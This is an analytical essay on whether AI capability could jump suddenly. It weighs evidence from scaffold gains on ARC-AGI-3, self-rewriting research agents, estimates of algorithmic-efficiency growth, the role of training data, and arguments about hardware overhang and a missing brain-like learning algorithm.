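Karten's *Continual Harness* reported that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at the end of June 2026 was 1.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2 per cent on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Scaffolds then raised scores much further. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing old material raised the score to 38.3 per cent. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Opus 5 completed every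 level in a minimal, general-purpose scaffold. NVIDIA reached a perfect score on all 25 public games with an agent architecture it had also used to optimise chip software.

The verified scores and the developers' scores may not cover the same games, and anyone can study the public games while building a scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's paper, warns that people can put their own intelligence into a scaffold by adding strategies for these particular games. One such scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. This objection applies less to the Strands result, because developers use the same scaffold for ordinary work.

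This is the best evidence against premise 1 so far. The trained weights of Opus 5 evidently already had most of the ability the games required, and ordinary software was enough to elicit it within weeks or months of release. But the official scaffold lacked tools that almost every working agent has, so the gain shows how much worse a model performs without them. A laboratory whose agents already have those tools can't get the same gain by adding them.

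### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

If a scaffold is a program and models can write programs, an agent can improve its own scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an early example from 2024, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It starts with a short program that improves other programs by asking a language model for several new versions and keeping the one that scores best. The program then applies this process to its own code. The loop requires no training run, so it comes close to the self-editing AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

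Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. The agent receives some code and a measurable goal, such as a more accurate model, and tries one change after another until it uses up a fixed budget. In each round of self-improvement, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the first agent and their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best one. The new version then works through a set of research tasks with the same budget as before. It replaces the old version only if its solutions do better on data withheld from it. The weights of the models underlying both agents stay fixed.

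The system ran for eight days without human help, tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company behind the study, had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

The changes that survived were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, so it could use its whole budget refining one idea. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. The original also included its entire history in every request to the model. The final version sends a short summary, and adds recent error messages if errors are common. This made requests 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run.

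Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. Higher is better on each, but the scales differ:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Rewrite 47 | Rewrite 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: optimisation contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
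| FML-Bench: machine-learning research | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains clearly carried over, even to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. By rewrite 47 the agent had made essentially all its progress on three of the four benchmarks, and after that it improved further only on the optimisation contests.

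The final scaffold transferred well to other models, though unevenly. On ALE-Bench, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5. Part of the improvement came from fixing a defect in the original scaffold, which ended 48 ALE-Bench runs early because its requests kept growing until they exceeded the model's context window.

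Other self-rewriting systems show similar transfer. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that scaffolds evolved on one set of programming problems also helped on two other sets and with different models. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), scaffolds evolved over ten generations with one model ranked first or second among the methods compared when a different model used them. But success is far from guaranteed. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had leading models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice after playing five practice games. Final scores across the 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and scores improved more on the practice games than on new ones.

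A takeoff depends mainly on whether a better agent is also better at making improvements. In the eight-day run, the human-built agent proposed every rewrite, so progress on the research agent could not speed up the search. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether it could, by letting the agent from rewrite 47 do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780, against 0.782 when the human-built agent did the rewriting from the same starting point. The self-improved agent reached that level in about half as many steps, but three runs of each are too few to tell whether that was luck. So far the experiment has produced a better research agent, but has not shown that this agent is better at making improvements.

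Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that an agent gains less from each new round of revision if it can choose only from a fixed set of changes. Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge that set for a while, so progress may not slow steadily, but a frozen model eventually limits it. Ord similarly expects that an AI redesigning only its scaffold would soon run out of improvements. The table above is consistent with this, although a single run is weak evidence.

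### Whether gains add up, last and come free

Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain from several enhancements on any one task is much lower than the product of their separate gains. The five gains in the first table multiply to about a million, which would be an enormous leap, but they come from different tasks. Some enhancements also overlap. For example, a calculator does nothing for an agent that already writes and runs programs.

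AlphaCode, a programming system, is a rare case in which DeepMind tested techniques by adding them one at a time. A version with a billion weights solved 6.7 per cent of problems at first, then 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and 12.2 per cent after each of six additions. The fourth and fifth additions account for nearly all the improvement, and all six together helped about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. METR's agent likewise gained only 8 points from the combination of better prompts, more tools and a model that ranked its actions.

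A new model can also learn in training what an enhancement used to add. Reasoning models, for instance, now learn to think step by step, so asking them to do so adds little. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in the bare official scaffold, while the older Opus 4.7 had scored only 5.2 per cent with a released scaffold. If this always happened, a scaffold would only achieve earlier what the next model could do without it.

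Absorption can be slow, however. In AISI's SWE-bench data, a new model in a minimal scaffold historically failed to match the best agent of the previous generation. Stronger models may also get more out of a technique. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, and a general-purpose scaffold raised the score of Opus 5, already the best model on ARC-AGI-3, to nearly 100 per cent. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds, with mixed results. Stronger models depended less on the scaffold when the pass mark was below full credit (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full credit counted (+0.16).

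Many enhancements also shift compute from training to inference. An AlphaCode model given 1,000 times as many attempts at each problem did better than one trained with about 100 times as much compute. This matters in a takeoff because a laboratory wants to run many copies of its best system at once. The 3-billion-weight model in the earlier example could write nine billion answers with the compute used to train it. With a verifier that makes each answer take 200 times as much compute, it could write only 45 million.

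Better results do not always require more spending. Srikanth and colleagues held the budget fixed, so their gains came from using it better. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher in the PI scaffold at $4.66 per task than in another scaffold at $19.94. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that tokens per solved task varied fortyfold between combinations whose success rates differed by at most 8 points. Finding the working scaffold that uses the least compute would let a laboratory immediately run more copies of the same model on the same chips.

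### Whether any of these gains is a discontinuity

A gain counts as a discontinuity only if it equals many years of earlier progress. In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the improvement for the same money is roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 equals about 14 months of progress, and a gain of 20 equals about 26 months. The true equivalents are shorter because budgets were also growing. These gains are useful head starts on suitable tasks but fall well short of a discontinuity.

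A few estimates are larger. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, using about 0.3 per cent of the original training compute. Judged by how often people preferred the answers, this improved the model as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, equivalent to about six years of progress. But the fine-tuning had trained the model specifically to give answers people preferred, and it brought no gain on many other language tests. It made an existing ability much easier to use, which can matter a great deal commercially without making the model far more intelligent.

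The length of tasks that agents can complete is a broader measure. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. At that rate, a scaffold that doubled the length would provide the equivalent of less than five months of progress. To match five years of progress, it would have to increase the length about 7,000-fold. On a different set of tasks, METR found no reliable difference between commercial scaffolds and its own.

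On ARC-AGI-3, a scaffold raised scores from 30 to nearly 100 per cent with no change to the model. This looks more like a jump, but an ordinary model release had raised the verified record from 1.5 to 30 per cent in the month before. At that rate, the scaffold delivered months of progress at most.

If a laboratory found a new technique worth a factor of 20 on the day its AI reached human level, it could still gain up to two years of progress within a week on the tasks that suit the technique. Going from there to far beyond human ability would take a series of such techniques whose gains kept adding up. In the eight-day run, gains on three of the four outside benchmarks stopped about halfway through.

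## How much better training methods add on the same hardware

Premise 3 of the cost argument is that each training run brings a modest, foreseeable step in capability. A lab could take a much bigger step if it found far better training methods and used them on the chips it already had. To judge how likely that is, we need to know how fast methods have been improving and whether they would have improved as fast if training compute had stayed the same.

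### Measuring what compute leaves unexplained

Researchers measure progress in training methods as the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. One way to estimate the rate is to take the models that reached a given capability level with less compute than any before them, plot that compute against their release dates and fit a line. Another is to fit an equation to many models at once.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a standard formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting the next token, from its number of weights and the amount of text it trained on. It then assumes that each weight and each token becomes more useful by a constant percentage every year, and finds the percentages that best fit 231 models from 2012 to 2023. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months,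 a 2.7-fold gain each year, which people usually round to three.

The equation includes each model's size, data and date, but not what its developers did differently. The yearly gain is therefore the improvement left over after accounting for growth in compute. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way. The gain includes both new model designs and better training text, and Ho and colleagues warn that their method can't separate their effects.

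Later estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI and guessed that efficiency now rises about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, fitted trend lines to the models that needed the least training compute at each level of capability. The median trend was a 16-fold efficiency gain a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold.

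| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, judged by loss | 2012–2023 | Equation fitted to 231 models | about 3 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's essay) | All stages of training | 2026 | Judgement from published estimates | about 10 |
| MIRI | Matching a level that others have already reached | 2023–2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 to 60 |

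### Why the estimates differ

The highest figures are for catching up with existing models, which is easier than being the first to reach their level. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can train a small model on the large one's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation can't produce a model better than any that exists.

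Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that training efficiency improved much faster for reaching low scores than at the frontier. They compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute that major developers needed for a low score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Improvements shared across the field were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period. The best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. A takeoff has to surpass every existing model, so the slower rate at the frontier is the relevant one.

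The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on the performance target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to recognise images with 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent accuracy halved every 20 days. So few models perform near the top that comparing a single pair can produce an absurd result. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, training efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

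Fitting an equation to many models reduces this noise but introduces a bias. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories choose how much to train after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods use less data, the equation underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress over time. Controlled experiments suggest that data matters about nine times as much as the fitted equation implies, so the estimated rate of progress could be nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the bias could also run the other way if the laboratories with the best methods use the most data.

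A rate of "several times a year" is therefore plausible but poorly measured. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it should be about a million times more efficient, which puzzles Ho because the two models' designs are fairly similar.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. The rate Ho and colleagues estimated compounds to a saving of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade, although no models in their data directly showed a saving that large.

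The team started with ablations, replacing components of a modern model of only 3.6 million weights with older ones, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. No single improvement halved the compute needed. Moving a step called normalisation earlier in each layer reduced it by a factor of 1.87, a newer optimisation procedure by 1.67 and a better way of marking word positions by 1.44.

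If their separate gains had multiplied, four changes made since 2017 would have improved efficiency 3.55-fold, but a model with all four reversed was only 1.33 times less efficient. The older parts evidently work better with one another than they do in a modern model. Reversing everything, including the basic architecture, made the model 7.9 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for techniques they couldn't easily test, such as better data, and reached a total gain of only 76-fold.

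Most of the missing gain seems to come from the architecture. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Today's models are Transformers, which can access every earlier token directly. When the team trained both kinds at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute.

The curves they fitted show how this works. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody could predict every word. For a Transformer of the 2017 type, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 18.5 per cent of the rest. For an LSTM it removes about 14 per cent. The LSTM would need 21 times as much compute to match what the Transformer gains from ten times as much, so every tenfold increase multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.1:

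| Compute used by the Transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

The Transformer is the same in every row, but anyone who measured progress against LSTMs while budgets grew would record a steady rise in algorithmic efficiency. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, which is enough to increase the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs by about 60 per cent a year with no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of increasingly large modern mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of these models improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary modern Transformers.

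The second gain that depends on scale came from a better balance between model size and training text. Influential advice from 2020 had led developers to put too much of their growing compute budgets into bigger models and too little into more text. A 2022 study, known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, corrected this. At 2023 compute budgets of about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3.7-fold gain from the correction and a 352-fold gain from the earlier switch from LSTMs to Transformers, excluding the correction. The other changes they counted add a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

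The total is uncertain. If the difference between the two architectures' slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 36,000. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gave 6,930, and a later revision of the paper halved that figure. The share from scale-dependent changes was around 90 per cent in each version.

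Ho finds the argument persuasive but not conclusive. It extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, and it can't easily explain why AI kept improving over the previous year while training compute grew little. Evidence from existing models can't settle whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study that Ho worked on, had too few suitable models to test this.

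Cunningham and colleagues reported that the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which fits the ablations even less well. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so replacing LSTMs contributed nothing to this fall. Growing budgets didn't contribute either, because the target stayed the same. Either better data accounts for much of the fall, or the ablations missed a good deal of it.

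A separate experiment by the University of Chicago's XLab gave results close to those of the ablations. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the group's tests on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three changes that work at any scale together raised efficiency about 3.5-fold. Another, which saves memory in large models, did not improve training at that size. Drawing on the wider literature, Josephson estimates that perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain has come from methods that need a lot of compute to be effective.

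### What people count as algorithmic progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that "algorithmic progress" covers at least five different things. One is improvement to the core learning method. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, this has produced a gain of less than about tenfold since 2018, or 30 per cent a year. Another is the set of techniques that let models handle long documents without running out of memory, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify.

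Developers can also speed up training by fitting it to particular chips. This saves time rather than calculation, and time is what matters in a takeoff. Byrnes guesses that this work can make a careless first version 20 times faster, then another three times faster some months later. The chips' top speed limits these gains. A reader of the essay collected figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, which used between 30 and 55 per cent of their chips' theoretical peak. A run at 40 per cent can become at most 2.5 times faster, unless it can switch to less precise arithmetic. Much of this work only keeps that percentage from falling as clusters grow.

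Byrnes puts better data in its own category. The last category covers changes that add new abilities more than they save compute, such as training models to reason at length or work with images.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the work to the chips and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these guesses to show that such an explanation is possible. If they are about right, improvements other than cheaper hardware cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

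### How much of it is better data

The largest factor in that breakdown is data, and some researchers think it explains most of the progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Their architectures are almost identical, but Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training included huge amounts of generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Laboratories also pay companies to have doctors and other experts write problems and worked answers, and two such companies had revenues of around $1 billion each.

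Millidge had no measurements, and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which mattered more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published model recipes with public text collections, using one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. They trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

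Together the two gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold in total, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying their separate gains would give. Patel and Han give several reasons why this rate is slow compared with the estimates in the first table. Their models were too small to benefit from some inventions, including those that keep very large runs stable. The public collections also left out expert-written and machine-generated data, which laboratories now use heavily.

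The result may not carry over to leading models. Filtering helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model can take in almost any text, and filtering may leave it with too little. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful with enough compute.

If data does account for most of the gains, it is unclear whether a takeoff could happen. A laboratory can't make people write new text faster, and it can gain only so much by filtering the existing internet. Millidge thinks that covering every human skill with expert examples would be slow and expensive, and an unlikely route to sudden superintelligence. But AI could do much of the work of preparing data. In a comment that Patel and Han report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers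 could compare data collections in small training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined whether data shortages could stop AI progress from accelerating, and concluded that they would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

### What this means for a takeoff on fixed hardware

Hardware takes a long time to build, so a takeoff lasting weeks or months would have to run mostly on chips that already exist. If past efficiency gains depended on ever larger training runs, better methods would add less on the same hardware than those gains suggest. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency would have risen 155-fold by 2025, instead of 21,400-fold, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed for a given result would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7.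 Almost all of that slower improvement comes from the switch to Transformers.

Training compute once increased a hundredfold between OpenAI's GPT generations. Better methods on fixed hardware would take two years to match that increase at Ho's central rate of tenfold a year, and more than six and a half years at twofold a year. In six months, they would give a factor of 3.2 at the higher rate and 1.4 at the lower one. For a hard takeoff, methods would have to improve much faster than they do now, or one new method would have to bring an unusually large gain.

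The Transformer is the best example of a large gain, though how large it was at the time is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 7-fold, or nearly two years of progress at their rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 77-fold at 2017 budgets, which would be about four years. Both are large gains for one invention, but far short of the 700-fold gain that would bring seven years of progress at once.

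The first of several replies to the argument from fixed hardware is that a lab can make a training run larger by taking chips from its experiments. Final runs account for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute, so this could in principle make them about ten times larger. Larger runs would also gain more from any method that works better at larger scale, though the lab could make this shift only once.

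Forethought adds that past progress is a less reliable guide to future progress when the gains from a method depend on scale. Some methods may show their advantage only at amounts of compute that nobody has reached yet. If AI learned to do research just after a large expansion of hardware, it might find many such methods and could use them without more hardware. Nobody knows how common such methods are. People may have underrated mixture of experts, for example, because they tested it on small models. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

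The most serious reply is that Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues and XLab all left out what happens after pretraining, yet Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the last two years to reinforcement learning, which is done at that stage. In its most successful form, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, trained this way, gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. Such gains could help explain how GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

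Nobody knows whether such gains would continue on fixed hardware. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it, and small models stop improving at a much lower level. But no experiment has measured how the gain changes with compute, and public data on how much compute laboratories use after pretraining is too sparse to show a trend. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

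AIs doing research might also find better ideas than people have. They could discover methods that improve steeply with scale, or many small improvements that work at any scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard, because otherwise people would have found them already, and expects a shortage of compute to hold progress back. Still, Ho gives about a 15 per cent chance that methods could improve 100,000-fold in a single year once AI does the research. An improvement that large would take five years at today's estimated rate of tenfold a year.

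## Whether one new idea could release unused capacity in existing hardware

Making AI training 100,000 times more efficient would bring it roughly level with the human brain, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If a single discovery brought most of that gain, AI could leap ahead without any new hardware. The argument that this might happen has four premises:

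1. Far more efficient learning than today's is possible.
2. It depends on one or a few ideas that nobody has found yet.
3. The hardware needed to exploit those ideas is already installed.
4. Whoever finds them first can put that hardware to use at once.

A gain of that size would count as a discontinuity, because it would bring at least five years of progress at once.

### Efficiency compared with the brain

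The brain is the main evidence that far more efficient learning is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their estimate of the brain's computation from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. As *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* explains, Cotra assumed that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood. MacAskill and Moorhouse then projected that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ FLOP if training compute kept growing at its past rate, and supposed that it would be as capable as a human. On those assumptions, GPT-6 would need about 100,000 times as much computation as a person to reach the same capability.

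Both numbers are soft. The projection predates GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Nobody knows how much computation a brain does, either. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* that 10¹⁴ FLOP a second is already a very conservative upper bound. Changing the assumptions moves the answer a long way:

| Compute needed to train a human-level model | Gap if a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | Gap if a brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP a second |
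|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The comparison also assumes that the model and the person end up with the same abilities. A leading model knows far more facts and languages than anyone alive, and its training compute went into learning all of them. Cotra gave the human-lifetime figure 5 per cent of the weight in a forecast of when AI would transform the world. But the brain needn't be the limit on efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in a lifetime it sees about one ten-thousandth of the data that would be ideal for its size.

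The gap in data looks even bigger. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. But a new method makes installed hardware more useful only if it reduces calculation, and a method can reduce the data needed without doing that. A system that learned from a million times less text but did a million times more calculation on each word would need the same chips for just as long.

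Most known ways of closing the data gap do work like this, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). EfficientZero V2, for example, beats the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It uses extra computation to build a model of each game, plan inside that model and repeatedly rework its old experience. The essay attributes much of the remaining gap to people's prior knowledge. In a 2018 experiment, people finished a simple platform game in less than two minutes, but needed more than 20 when researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects.

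Patel doubts that prior knowledge explains why people need so much less data than models, since the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes. Blind and deaf people receive much less sensory data but are just as intelligent. Bigger models wouldn't close the gap either. In the standard formula, one part of a model's loss shrinks with its size and another with its training data. Making the model infinitely large would remove the first part, but by Patel's calculation it would still need about a tenth as much data as the original model to reach the same loss. People are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than the original model.

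So people probably do learn in some way that AI developers haven't matched. How much compute it would save is much less clear.

### Byrnes's case for a simple missing algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the fullest recent case that AI is missing one idea. He predicts that large language models will never reach superintelligence and that a more brain-like kind of AI will. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million units. The genome is small, so the design can't be very complicated. Yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets, though their ancestors on the savannah needed none of these.

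Byrnes infers from this that training a human-level AI of the new kind would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. That is less than half of what the small model EngGPT2 used. A single gaming chip might be enough. Byrnes expects that going from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research and about two years of calendar time. He doesn't rule out that an AI could pass both points within one week of a single training run.

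Byrnes expects such a short gap because language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings a model close to human level but, he argues, adds little after that. An AI that learned without imitation would have to start from nothing, but the method that got it to human level should keep improving it past that point.

The compute figure is the weakest part. It rests on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, and the essay doesn't defend it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* guesses that training would take at least 1,000 times the compute of the best gaming chip. That would put the discovery out of reach of a hobbyist but not of a large laboratory.

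One objection is that large laboratories would presumably have found such a valuable idea by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but offers the wheeled suitcase as an exception. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, to show that valuable ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time. Language models might eventually find the missing algorithm themselves, in which case the leap would start from a world that already had very capable AI. However, Byrnes expects them to be at most a useful tool in the search.

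There is some evidence that laboratories have searched well. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that several alternatives to the Transformer, including Mamba and xLSTM, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all face the same limit. Another reader replied that the limit could come from the approach they share. This reply is somewhat persuasive because Byrnes proposes a different way of learning, and rival architectures mostly learn the same way the Transformer does.

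### Continual learning as the missing part

One candidate for the missing idea is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A language model can pick up a new notation from one example, but its weights stay the same, so it loses what it learned when the session ends. A person who learns to operate a robot arm in an afternoon, by contrast, can still do it a week later.

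The first premise of the cost argument wouldn't apply to an AI with this ability, because it could improve while it worked, without waiting for a new training run. Its copies could also learn in parallel. If 10,000 copies each worked for a day, they would gather 27 years of experience between them, and every copy could benefit if developers found a reliable way to merge what each had learned.

Continual learning might use up spare hardware capacity instead of releasing it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that a solution to continual learning will combine a learned model of the world with a way to compress recent experience into the weights. Such a system could learn from few real interactions, but it would do far more computation on each.

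How suddenly it would arrive is also uncertain. One commenter on that essay thinks a working prototype could appear at any time and reach full scale within a year. The precedent is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which became central to training at every leading laboratory during 2025. A reader of Byrnes's essay hopes such systems will learn poorly at first, so that people see them improving and have time to react.

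### Chimpanzees and humans

In an essay, Byrnes repeats Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees, saying that not much evolution separates the two. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in structure, but only humans have built cities and gone to the moon. If a modest biological change had such an effect, a modest change to an AI might too. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* uses the same example to dispute the claim that intelligence grows smoothly with computation. The commenter suggests that anyone who argues that AI can't leap ahead of people should also explain how people leapt ahead of other animals.

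Culture explains a good deal of the difference. A Stone Age baby raised in a modern family would probably grow into a fairly ordinary adult, so people went from stone tools to rockets over tens of thousands of years with much the same brains. The decisive change may have been the ability to learn from one another and build up knowledge. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, so AI may already have made much of that change.

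Evolution could also leave a large gain in engineering ability unused for millions of years because survival didn't depend on it. AI developers test for the abilities they want, so they are more likely to pick up such gains as soon as they become available.

The evolution of the brain gives a reason to expect partial versions of any new method. Natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful more or less immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many improvements that each helped on their own. When readers debated this point in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one replied that someone copying a modern steam engine may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the engine gradually. The same reader suggested that rats might already have all the fundamental ideas. In that case, evolution still had to solve problems such as supplying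 a larger brain with oxygen, whereas a researcher could change one number and buy more chips.

Both replies are possible, but neither gives a reason to think the last piece matters most. The chimpanzee comparison shows that similar brains can lead to very different results, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the change would seem sudden to a developer who measures progress every week.

### A hundredfold gain on today's clusters

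A hardware overhang exists when a new method would immediately let existing hardware do much more. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) developed the idea in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, and Anders Sandberg summarised their argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If hardware is what holds AI back, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford enough computing power. They will have little left over to run more copies, so further progress will have to wait for more hardware. If software is what holds AI back, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the right software. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that takeoff would be gentler if human-level AI came early and sharper if it came late.

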